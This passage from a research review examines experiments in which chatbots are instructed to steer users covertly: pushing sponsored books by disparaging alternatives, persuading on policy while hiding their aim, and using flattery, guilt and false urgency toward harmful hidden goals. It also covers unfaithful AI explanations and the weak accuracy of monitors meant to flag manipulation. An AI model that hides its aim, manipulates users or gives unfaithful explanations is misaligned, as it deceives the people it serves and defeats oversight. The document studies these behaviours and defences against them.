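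The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than when told simply to use facts. A tool that deleted every falsehood might therefore leave much of a chatbot's influence in place. In the experiment by Yeo and colleagues, however, invented or selective facts were more persuasive than truthful ones. But the arguments in that experiment were all of similar length, whereas a chatbot can compensate for weak facts by adding more of them.

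Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI might surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce a lot of information quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive. Users who argue with a chatbot that is trying to steer them therefore face an opponent that can out-persuade expert debaters.

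### Plausible, faithful and checkable explanations

A plausible explanation sounds convincing to the reader, while a faithful one correctly describes what led the AI to its answer. Li and Yin's experiment shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The computer generated the altered explanations without access to the AI model that had made the recommendations, so they contained no information about its reasoning, but people found them as transparent as the standard ones.

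Language models can produce the same mismatch without anyone altering their explanations. Danry and colleagues point out that a model may simply generate a justification that seems credible. In tests published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints to the answer in questions and checked whether the written reasoning of models that used a hint mentioned the hint. Usually it did not. Such tests cover only influences that researchers have planted, so they cannot show how often explanations are faithful in everyday conversations.

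A faithful explanation from an AI that is steering users would be very useful because it would reveal the hidden aim, for example "I recommend this book because my instructions tell me to sell it." Users cannot see whether an explanation is faithful, but they don't always need to know. If they can check the explanation, as in the maze experiments, it can protect them however the AI found its answer. Checking helps less when someone is choosing a book, because every reason the AI gives could be true and it could still leave out a better book.

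### Whether explanations can still protect people

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments mostly tested reasons people could not easily check. Fan and colleagues' results give this some support. On easy questions, trust was 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones, while on hard questions people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. Trust was also about a point lower for wrong answers in mathematics and logic, where a reader can follow the steps, but higher for wrong answers in biology and medicine, where the reader usually has to accept facts without checking them.

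These comparisons are indirect, because people may already have known the answers to the easy questions. The maze experiments give stronger evidence that explanations help more when they are easy to check, but an AI trying to steer users would avoid giving reasons they could easily check. Checkability would therefore protect people only if the interface or the operator's rules required it, for instance by making a shopping assistant show the prices and specifications of competing products in a standard format.

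The other reply is that the explanation should come from someone other than the AI trying to steer the user, because an independent explainer has no reason to defend that AI's advice. The economic models of competing advisers suggest that a second source can protect users who can recognize a sound objection. The experiments described here support this only indirectly. In the headline experiment, honest explanations widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false headlines from 1.94 to 2.16 points, a modest benefit compared with the effect of a wrong label.

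Li and Yin's helpful explanations also came from a system separate from the AI that gave the advice. They improved accuracy by steering people towards the answer the researchers' method selected, without giving them a better way to judge it themselves. Users would therefore have to trust the explainer instead of the adviser. None of these experiments showed people an honest and a misleading explanation of the same answer side by side, the situation that users with an independent monitor would face.

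## Experiments on telling users what the chatbot is and what it wants

Few people check a chatbot's reasons, but they can use a disclosure about the chatbot without examining every argument. European law now requires that users be told they are dealing with an AI. In an experiment the week before this rule took effect, such a notice barely changed a chatbot's influence, while a notice that also disclosed the chatbot's aim and instructions cut that influence by about half. However, shoppers who were warned about a persuasive chatbot and saw labels on the sponsored books chose those books nearly as often as shoppers who got neither the warning nor the labels.

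### What Article 50 requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and other AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know from the start that they are dealing with AI. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed only some of the article's obligations. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists one grace period, which gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The duty to identify a chatbot had none. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

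A provider can leave out the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission wants providers to read this exception narrowly. Another exception covers systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public can use them to report a crime. The Commission's guidelines, whose text it approved in July 2026, also place recommender systems outside the duty (European Commission, 2026). The duty would therefore apply to a bookshop's chatbot but not to the ranking on its search page.

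According to the Commission's guidelines, the notice should help people make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. A European Commission press release, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026), adds the aim of "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". But a chatbot that opens with "I'm an AI assistant" meets the duty even if its operator has instructed it to sell particular books. Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting, but not what they are trying to get people to do.

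### Identity and intent in political conversations

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested both kinds of disclosure on 1,500 UK adults in late July 2026. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers chose 60 policies on which AI had been especially persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and reused the most effective instructions from that study. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, had to persuade people with facts and evidence without telling them that persuasion was its goal.

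The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments.

| Group | Card before the chat | Banner during the chat | Average shift towards the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disclosure | None | None | 12.6 points |
| Identity | The EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that the partner was an AI, not a person | "You are chatting with an AI chatbot" | 13.1 points |
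| Identity and intent | The same, plus the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, an extract from its instructions and its order to hide its aim | "This AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" | 6.3 points |

A label may have an effect that a study is too small to detect as statistically significant. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore set a limit of 3.7 points in advance, and their test ruled out any larger effect in either direction. After adjusting for people's initial ratings, they estimated that the identity label increased the shift by 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). At the favourable end of that interval, the label would have reduced the 12.6-point shift by only about 2 points.

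Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so few overlooked it. They probably learned nothing new from it, since 98% of the group without a disclosure also knew that they had talked to an AI. In that group, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label. Article 50 might not require a notice for a chatbot that is so obviously an AI. The rule matters most where people could mistake an AI for a person, for instance on the phone, and this experiment did not test such a case.

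Other evidence suggests that the label might not reduce influence there either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. They also cite a 2026 study by Gallegos and colleagues, in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People seem to respond more to the arguments than to whether an AI or a human makes them. They may still have a right to know what they are talking to, but that is a different reason for labelling than protecting them against manipulation.

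Adding the chatbot's intent to the card reduced the shift by 6.83 points compared with the identity label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). Only 79.1% of the people who saw this disclosure remembered it, and the estimated reduction among those who did was about 8.6 points. The shift was estimated to be smaller for all 60 policies, but this is limited evidence of consistency because each policy had only about eight people per group and the statistical method pulls the separate estimates towards the average.

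People who knew the chatbot's intent were more aware of its attempt to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported arguing against it more in their heads, and 15.5% wrote an explicit disagreement such as "not convinced", compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the identity label. They were not significantly angrier, and they did not cut the conversation short. These reactions fit the persuasion knowledge model, but the researchers measured them after the final rating, so the results cannot establish that the arguing caused the smaller shift.

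Rauchfleisch and Jungherr stress that their disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide that aim all at once, so any of the three could account for most of the effect. Revealing the instruction may have had an especially strong effect, since it gave people a reason to doubt the chatbot's good faith. Participants also saw the disclosure in only one conversation, and people who see the same banner every day may stop noticing it. The researchers described the chatbot honestly, but a real operator could call a sales pitch "personalized help", so they argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

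### Labels and a warning in the bookshop

The bookshop experiment tested disclosure on a choice with something at stake, since participants expected to receive the book they chose. Because of a logistical problem, the researchers paid them the price of the book instead, but participants didn't know this when choosing. Salvi and colleagues used five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them.

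Besides the search page, the neutral chatbot and the persuading chatbot, the researchers tested two other versions. In one, they warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products and labeled those titles "Sponsored". In the other, they told the chatbot to persuade shoppers so subtly that they would not notice. The ordinary persuading chatbot also had to hide its intent, but it was free to push hard.

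| Version | Chose a sponsored title | Noticed any bias | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept the book after debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuading chatbot with labels and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Subtly persuading chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

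With labels and a warning, the share of shoppers choosing a sponsored title was 5.7 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The disclosure improved recognition much more than it changed choices, raising the share who noticed any bias by 17.6 points. Even so, six in ten people who received the warning reported no bias, perhaps partly because some did not regard openly labelled promotion as bias.

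The researchers also asked participants who noticed a bias which titles the chatbot had favoured, and scored each person by the share of their picks that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The average score was 17.9% with the ordinary persuading chatbot, 35.1% with labels and 9.5% with the subtle version. These averages are low mainly because of the people who noticed no bias. Among those who noticed one in the labelled version, the average was 87.3%.

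The debriefing results are another sign that the labels left shoppers poorly informed. When shoppers learned which titles were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell almost as much in the labelled group (5.0 percentage points) as in the group without labels (5.2 points). In the labelled group, 23 people switched from their book to the dollar and three switched the other way. If the labels had already made the chatbot's influence clear, the debriefing should have changed fewer decisions in that group. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers saw the label as a fact about the book and did not use it to judge what the chatbot was telling them. However, the debriefing also described the study as being about manipulation, which may have put some people off their book regardless of what they already knew.

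The chatbot's tactics suggest why a label on the sponsored book might be the wrong warning. The persuading chatbot praised sponsored titles and described them at greater length, but its success was most strongly associated with adding caveats to the other books or giving them flat, brief descriptions that offered no reason to read them. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" next to one title may discount the praise for it without realizing that the descriptions of the other four are also slanted. Occasionally, the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The link between tactics and success is a correlation, because the model chose its own tactics in each conversation.

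The subtle chatbot lost more influence than the labelled one. The need to avoid suspicion cut its influence in half, from about 41 percentage points above the 20% expected by chance to 21. The remaining influence was harder to notice, and only 14.6% of shoppers noticed any bias.

### Why one disclosure worked better than the other

Chance could explain part of the difference between the two experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the labels and warning, adjusted for the number of comparisons, runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The disclosure may therefore have had a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. But halving the chatbot's influence would have required a fall of about 20 points measured against chance, or 17 against the neutral chatbot. Both lie outside the interval, so low precision does not explain why the disclosure fell so far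 short of the result in the political experiment.

Salvi and colleagues collected the data without labels in January 2026 and the data with labels in February, as two separate studies, which weakens the comparison. If the February shoppers happened to be easier to persuade, the labels may have worked better than they appear to have.

The political disclosure also revealed more. Its readers learned which position the chatbot would argue for and saw part of its instructions, including the order to hide its aim. Shoppers learned which products the chatbot would promote, but did not see its instructions to "strongly nudge" them. The political experiment gives this explanation some support, because adding information about intent to an otherwise identical card made the difference. However, shoppers were also warned that the chatbot would promote products, so the two experiments do not simply show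 that disclosing intent works where disclosing identity fails. A general warning may be too weak, or people may need to read the actual instructions. It is also possible that the order to hide the aim caused most of the resistance, and the labelled chatbot in the bookshop had no such order to reveal. Neither experiment tested these elements separately.

The kind of decision may also matter. Someone who distrusts a political chatbot can simply leave their rating unchanged. Shoppers had to choose a book to finish the task, and many probably had no favourite beforehand. Ignoring the chatbot would have meant comparing the books without its help, and a sponsored book could still be a good one. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither experiment used the same disclosure for both kinds of decision.

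People can also adjust political ratings more easily to make themselves look good. After reading that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion, they may report a smaller change so as not to seem gullible. If so, the chatbot's actual influence fell by less than the measured reduction of nearly seven points. This is less of a problem when people choose a book, because the choice determines what they receive. To test these explanations, researchers could show shoppers the chatbot's instructions, and could ask people after a political conversation to do something that costs them money, such as giving part of their bonus to the campaign.

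### The cost to honest persuaders

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used AI models to extract 12,681 factual claims from the political chatbot's conversations and check them against web sources, and 95.7% counted as accurate. The intent disclosure therefore halved the influence of mostly accurate information. Some discounting was reasonable, because accurate facts can still be one-sided. But the experiment didn't include a chatbot that gave balanced advice or one that relied on false claims, so we can't tell whether the disclosure helped people separate good arguments from bad ones or made them discount everything.

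An intent disclosure might reduce the influence of a health service's chatbot that encourages vaccination as much as that of a company's chatbot that sells useless supplements. The disclosure also harmed the reputation of the campaign behind the chatbot. Compared with people who saw only the identity label, those who knew the intent rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale, and supported stronger penalties against the campaign, by 0.35 points. They also felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. The identity label had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

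The loss of influence is easier to accept if that influence depended on people not knowing what the chatbot was for. A health service that tells people it wants them to get vaccinated can still present its evidence, and the political chatbot kept about half its influence under full disclosure. The more serious problem is that dishonest organizations could avoid the loss by lying about their intent, so a voluntary system would put the organizations that complied at a disadvantage.

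In the bookshop experiment, shoppers who saw "Sponsored" labels kept their book about as often as those who did not. They rated the experience slightly lower (4.03 out of 5 instead of 4.16), but the difference was not statistically significant. Companies might therefore readily accept these labels, although the evidence that they protect users is weaker than for the other disclosures.

### Extending the rules for political advertising

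EU law requires more openness about political advertising than about chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to be labelled as political and to name their sponsor. An advertiser that uses personal data to choose who sees an advertisement must also explain the main criteria and logic behind that choice. The regulation does not cover AI chatbots, but the researchers propose extending its reasoning to them. A persuasive chatbot would then have to disclose its aim and instructions as well as the fact that it is an AI.

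The proposal covers the information that made a difference in the researchers' experiment, whereas Article 50 covers information that nearly everyone already had. However, the experiment did not test the regulation's own requirements. It also did not vary whether people knew who the sponsor was, so it is unclear how much naming the sponsor protects them. For the same reason, it is unclear how much protection comes from the Commission's guidance that AI agents must disclose whom they act for.

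Lawmakers would also have to decide which chatbots count as persuasive. A language-tutoring chatbot has instructions to keep its students practising, and a warning that it is designed to influence them would be true but not very useful. If every chatbot carried such a warning, people would probably learn to ignore it. Limiting the duty to warn to political campaigns and paid promotion, where somebody usually knows they are paying for influence, would avoid much of this problem.

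Steering that results from training is harder to disclose. If a chatbot has learned to flatter users, its instructions may not mention flattery, so an operator could publish them in full and still leave users unaware of the tendency. Finding it would require testing the chatbot's behavior.

An operator could also keep a persuasive aim but reword the instructions so that they look harmless when published. The subtle bookshop chatbot shows how much a chatbot can still influence shoppers without obvious pushing. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest going beyond labels, for example by separating a shop's recommendations from its commercial goals, having independent auditors examine both the instructions and the chatbot's behaviour, or restricting the persuasive techniques it may use. A ban on disparaging unsponsored books would target the tactic most closely associated with the chatbot's success,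 and would not depend on shoppers noticing anything.

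## Experiments on warnings during the conversation

A warning during a chat can point to a particular reply while the person is still deciding how to respond, whereas a notice beforehand has to cover everything the chatbot might say. Two experiments published in the second half of 2026 tested such warnings with chatbots that steered their users. In one, people's beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden aim, but the interface had access to the chatbot's own plans, which a real monitor would rarely have. In the other, people followed 53.7% of the steered recommendations instead of 71.7%.

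### Learning the tactics in advance

Both experiments draw on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. As *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains, he based it on the idea that, as with vaccination, people who meet a weakened version of an argument learn to resist the full version. Later researchers applied the idea to false news under the name "prebunking". A typical lesson warns people about misleading content, shows them an example and explains the trick in it. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that the resistance extended to arguments the lesson had not covered. This matters for chatbots because nobody can list in advance everything they might say.

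After such lessons people usually catch more false stories, but they may simply have become suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime research on radar operators, separates suspicion from better judgement. A common measure of how well people tell false stories from true ones is

d′ = z(share of false stories judged false) − z(share of true stories judged false)

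where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with z(0.5) = 0. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | False stories judged false | True stories judged false | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lesson | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |
| Lesson that improves judgement | 75% | 30% | 1.20 |
| Lesson that only adds suspicion | 75% | 45% | 0.80 |

A study that counted only the false stories would score both lessons equally.

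*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Game and video lessons made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or trusting overall.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford now leans towards thinking that inoculation works, but still sees room for doubt. A 2023 reanalysis of earlier studies found that the lessons made people more sceptical of all news but no better at telling true from false, and an independent experiment in 2024 reached the same conclusion. All 33 experiments in the newer analysis come from one extended research group, so they may share a flaw, such as false stories that are unrealistically easy to spot.

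Better judgement may not change behaviour. A 2023 meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculation made misinformation 0.36 standard deviations less believable but did not significantly change whether people intended to share it. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 7,286 people on lessons about emotional manipulation. The lessons helped people identify this manipulation, but improved their ability to tell true from false only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy.

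### From news stories to live chats

Most of this research used headlines, posts and other fixed content. A chatbot, however, can drop an argument that fails and try another, and its manipulative replies are mixed with helpful ones. Smith and colleagues also point out that a false headline has an obvious correction, whereas people who learn that a chatbot is manipulating them may still not know what to do with its advice.

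*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested whether a short warning before a live chat helps protect people from political persuasion. The warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

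Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by an estimated 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The general warning did not reveal which side the chatbot would argue for. In the second experiment, some people were also told this, but it added almost nothing. The general warning reduced the change by 3.23 points on a 100-point scale, narrowly missing statistical significance, and the specific one reduced it by 3.50. This is surprising, because the intent disclosure tested by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a chatbot's influence, while an AI label did nothing. Perhaps people mainly need a reminder that a chatbot can have a motive, although the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit from naming the motive.

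The 48% figure is also less certain than its interval suggests. In points, the pooled reduction was 2.06, about a quarter of the average change of 8.42 without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently. However, some people with extreme initial views would probably have moved towards the middle without any persuasion. If so, the chatbot caused less than 8.42 points of change, and the warnings removed a larger share of its influence.

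People who saw a warning did not lose a significant amount of trust in generative AI in general (0.83 points out of 100). This is encouraging, but trust is an attitude, and every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so it is still unknown whether warned people would take sound advice from an honest chatbot.

### Revealing tactics as the chatbot uses them

Smith and colleagues tested their interface, DISARM, on a chatbot adapted from an earlier experiment, PUPPET. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment, which had 1,035 participants in the US and the UK. In PUPPET, participants asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Depending on the group, the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, a hidden aim meant to benefit people, or no hidden aim. A harmful aim might be to promote risky investments or to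 make a lonely user depend on the AI. To pursue a hidden aim, the chatbot could use 17 tactics, including flattery, guilt, false urgency and appeals to authority.

Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Those whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. When the researchers repeated the study with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people, the average size of the change was almost identical.

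The DISARM experiment, with 488 people in the US, used only harmful aims and went as follows:

1. Participants rated eight statements, which the researchers had chosen because they produced the largest shifts in PUPPET.
2. The system offered each person two to four topics on which their belief and confidence were low, and the person picked one.
3. They exchanged seven to ten messages with the chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.
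4. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 people, assigned at random, began to receive warnings. The other 250 never did.
5. Everyone rated the statement again.

Before writing each reply, the chatbot made a plan that named at most one tactic and one hidden aim. DISARM turned these plans into warnings. It first showed an unmissable notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, which also named the kind of pressure in its latest reply. After a short tutorial, people could use or ignore the tags under manipulative replies and the highlighted explanations behind them. These explanations also named the tactic and the aim it might serve. A summary modelled on a nutrition label counted the manipulative replies and listed the tactics and aims so far.

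An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat. The 12 people who tried it rarely used the panel and found it overwhelming, so the researchers replaced it with the summary.

People's ratings moved an average of 15.30 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.30 points with it, a relative reduction of 78%. After adjustment for topic, the difference between the groups was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3), so the true reduction could be anything from about half the shift to all of it.

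The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 15.30 points came from manipulation. People discussed topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. If the ratings would have risen by 3 points anyway, the warnings removed nearly all of the chatbot's influence. But the chatbot had instructions to back off when someone resisted, so the warnings might be less effective against a more persistent chatbot.

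People's confidence in their ratings rose by about 11 points in both groups. The warnings therefore changed the final ratings without making people less confident in them.

DISARM's warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their plans to follow its advice. On seven-point scales, belief in its good intentions averaged 3.51 with the warnings and 5.02 without, a gap of 0.84 standard deviations. Intention to act on at least some of its advice averaged 3.23 with the warnings and 4.24 without, a gap of 0.52 standard deviations. The researchers then told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do. Among people who had received no warnings, intention to follow its advice fell only to 3.63, still above the warned group's earlier 3.23, so learning about manipulation afterwards may not fully undo its effect.

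Smith and colleagues also coded all 1,927 messages that people in the DISARM group sent to the chatbot. In 40.5% of them, people continued the conversation without resisting. They disputed the content of the advice in 28.4% and tried to redirect the chatbot in 24.0%, for example by asking for other options. They challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. However, people sent about eight messages each and the warnings started after the third reply, so roughly a third of these messages may have come before any warning. The researchers did not code the other group's messages, so it is unclear from these figures whether DISARM made people resist more.

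People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28). The experiment does not show whether arguing protected people, because those who already disagreed would also have argued more.

### Detecting manipulation from the text alone

DISARM shows what warnings can achieve when they are based on the chatbot's own plans. An operator that wanted to manipulate people would not share those plans with a monitor, and a chatbot that had learned a manipulative habit in training might never write down a plan. So an independent tool would normally have to work from the conversation alone.

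Smith and colleagues tried this and gave up. Two of them labelled the tactics and aims in 100 replies, and a language model did the same. To compare the labels, they used kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each label 20 of 100 replies as manipulative. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 68, because most replies would get no label from either person. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

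The two researchers agreed only moderately, with kappas between 0.352 and 0.486. The model's agreement with them was between 0.010 and 0.106, barely better than guessing. In PUPPET, two trained annotators chose the same tactic for 55% of the chatbot's replies (0.47 on a measure similar to kappa). If people disagree this often about which tactic a reply contains, there is no clear standard for judging an automatic detector.

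Language models can label other features of conversations much better. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a model's labels on real chat messages agreed with the majority of human annotators at a kappa of 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the humans themselves. The model was less reliable on some rare, serious cases. The researchers confirmed 82 of the 133 messages it had marked as expressing violent thoughts. The categories differed from DISARM's, so the result does not show that a model could detect manipulation equally well.

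Even an accurate label may not show which conversations change people's minds. Shen and colleagues applied four published methods for judging manipulation or persuasion to all 1,035 PUPPET conversations. Of the nine resulting scores, only an overall rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.137). The comparison counted movement in either direction, which may have hidden some of the link.

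The researchers then used language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation. The best predictions, from GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual changes, but they were off by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 points for predicting that nobody would change. A tool that warned only people who seemed about to change their minds would therefore make many mistakes.

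### A watchdog beside the chat

*AI Watchdog* tested warnings from a monitor that relied on the text alone. An animated dog sat beside the chat and barked when a separate language model, Llama 3.3, detected one of five manipulative habits: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, introducing unrequested topics, or encouraging harmful behaviour. The dog named the suspected habit and asked a question to make the person reconsider the reply, but gave no advice.

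The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and prepared a presentation about social media with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot was instructed to use one of the five habits, and the participant then faced a decision. For instance, it described one hotel warmly and another in a single flat sentence, although the hotel it favoured cost more and had lower ratings. The researchers assigned 30 people to each of five groups.

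| Group | Steered recommendations followed | Manipulative replies flagged by participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing before the tasks | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warnings produced a significant reduction, of 18 points. A rough 95% confidence interval, based on the spread of the results, is 8 to 28 points. In the hotel decision, 13% of the participants given these warnings picked the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those without help.

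Having to write a reply did not make the warnings work better, and cognitive forcing has had mixed results in other tasks. The researchers suggest that writing may use up the attention people need to examine the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. With only 30 people per group, the difference between the two kinds of warning could also be due to chance. The effect of the briefings narrowly missed significance and could be due to chance too, but the much larger experiments by Orchinik and Rand suggest that preparing people beforehand can have a real effect.

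Following the chatbot was not always a mistake, because the suggestions it made after flattering someone could have been good. People accepted 77.0% of these suggestions, but only 29.3% of the recommendations that favoured a brand, where they could compare two named options. Participants also had little reason to check the chatbot's advice, because nobody had to pay for the trip or give the presentation.

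### Why the two results are hard to compare

Both experiments support the conclusion that warnings during a conversation can reduce a steering chatbot's influence, but they differ too much to show which design is better.

| | Smith and colleagues | *AI Watchdog*, dismissible warnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the warnings | The chatbot's own plan | A separate model reading the text |
| What the warnings revealed | The tactic and the hidden aim | The suspected habit |
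| Task | Advice on a topic the person chose | Two set tasks with scripted manipulation |
| Outcome | Rating of a belief | Choices in imaginary tasks |
| People per group | 250 and 238 | 30 |
| Result without and with warnings | 15.30 and 3.30 points | 71.7% and 53.7% |

The watchdog's 18-point reduction is 25% of the original compliance rate, far below DISARM's 78%. But people would have accepted some of the chatbot's suggestions without any steering. If they would have accepted 50% of them, a hypothetical figure, steering would account for only 21.7 points of compliance, and the warnings would have removed 83% of its effect. The researchers had no group with an honest chatbot, from which they could have measured the real share.

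Better information probably explains part of DISARM's effect, since its warnings revealed the chatbot's aim without relying on a detector to infer it. But people received the notice, the tags, the explanations and the summary together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the effect. A simple notice after the third reply might have produced much of the reduction by itself.

### Recognizing manipulation and resisting it

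Four out of five participants in the watchdog experiment never flagged a manipulative reply. People who received dismissible warnings followed fewer recommendations, but they flagged hardly more replies than people without help and did not report more awareness of manipulation afterwards. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, by contrast, labels made people better at identifying the promoted titles but did not significantly reduce how often they chose them. Together, these results suggest that recognising manipulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting it.

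There is stronger evidence that awareness of manipulation is not enough to protect people. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2024 experiment by Werner and colleagues in which people who correctly noticed an assistant's steering still often picked the promoted option. In the watchdog experiment itself, people flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other habit (14% of the time), but still accepted 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. A person can dislike a chatbot pretending to remember the smell of Parisian bread and still want to visit the bakery it suggests. Smith and colleagues also point to research on biased human advisers, which found that disclosing the bias could make people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

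It is less clear that people can resist manipulation without recognizing it. Flagging a message took an extra click, and people who had just seen the dog bark at it had little reason to flag it as well. The awareness survey avoids this problem, but with 30 people per group it could have missed a moderate difference.

People who scored higher on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more manipulative replies, but they followed the chatbot's recommendations about as often as people who scored lower.

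### False alarms and repeated warnings

When the researchers were choosing the watchdog's detector, Llama 3.3's labels matched their script on 92% of replies. During the experiment, agreement fell to about 80% (a kappa of roughly 0.6). This is far better than DISARM's result, probably because the watchdog had to detect five fairly obvious habits that the chatbot was instructed to display. Two researchers also checked a sample of 150 replies. Each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 replies scripted to contain it and in only two of the 99 meant to be neutral.

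In the group with dismissible warnings, the detector flagged about 87% of the scripted manipulative replies and about 23% of the neutral ones, so nearly a third of its warnings were false, judged against the script. That share would be much larger in ordinary use, where manipulation is presumably rarer than ten replies in 28. If one reply in 50 were manipulative, the detector would flag about 17 of the 20 manipulative replies in every 1,000, along with about 220 neutral ones, so only around 7% of its warnings would be correct.

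False alarms could lead people to ignore the warnings or to reject good advice. *AI Watchdog* describes research on wearable fact-checkers in which mistaken warnings turned people away from accurate information. Neither experiment could properly measure these effects, because neither included an honest chatbot. Some decisions in the watchdog's tasks followed neutral replies, but *AI Watchdog* reports compliance only for the steered decisions. PUPPET already has versions of the chatbot with a beneficial aim and with no hidden aim, so adding DISARM to those conversations would be a natural next test.

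Limited evidence suggests that distrust could spread to other AI assistants. After Smith and colleagues told all participants about the manipulation, those who had used DISARM rated AI assistants in general as less concerned with users' interests than they had at the start (4.18 out of 7, down from 4.61). The rating barely changed among participants who had used the same chatbot without DISARM. Some extra caution may be reasonable, but an everyday tool should not make people distrust assistants that serve them well.

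Warnings also lose their effect as people get used to them. *AI Watchdog* cites computer security research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline. People also disregard messages more often when the messages interrupt a task. The dog barked about 13 times in 28 replies, which few people would tolerate every day. DISARM interrupted people only once and then left the details optional. Both experiments lasted a single session, so neither shows whether people would still respond to the warnings after a month.

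Sometimes the best response to a warning is to leave the conversation. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot" that reassures people it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment could not show whether warnings would have prompted them to stop.

### Who runs the monitor

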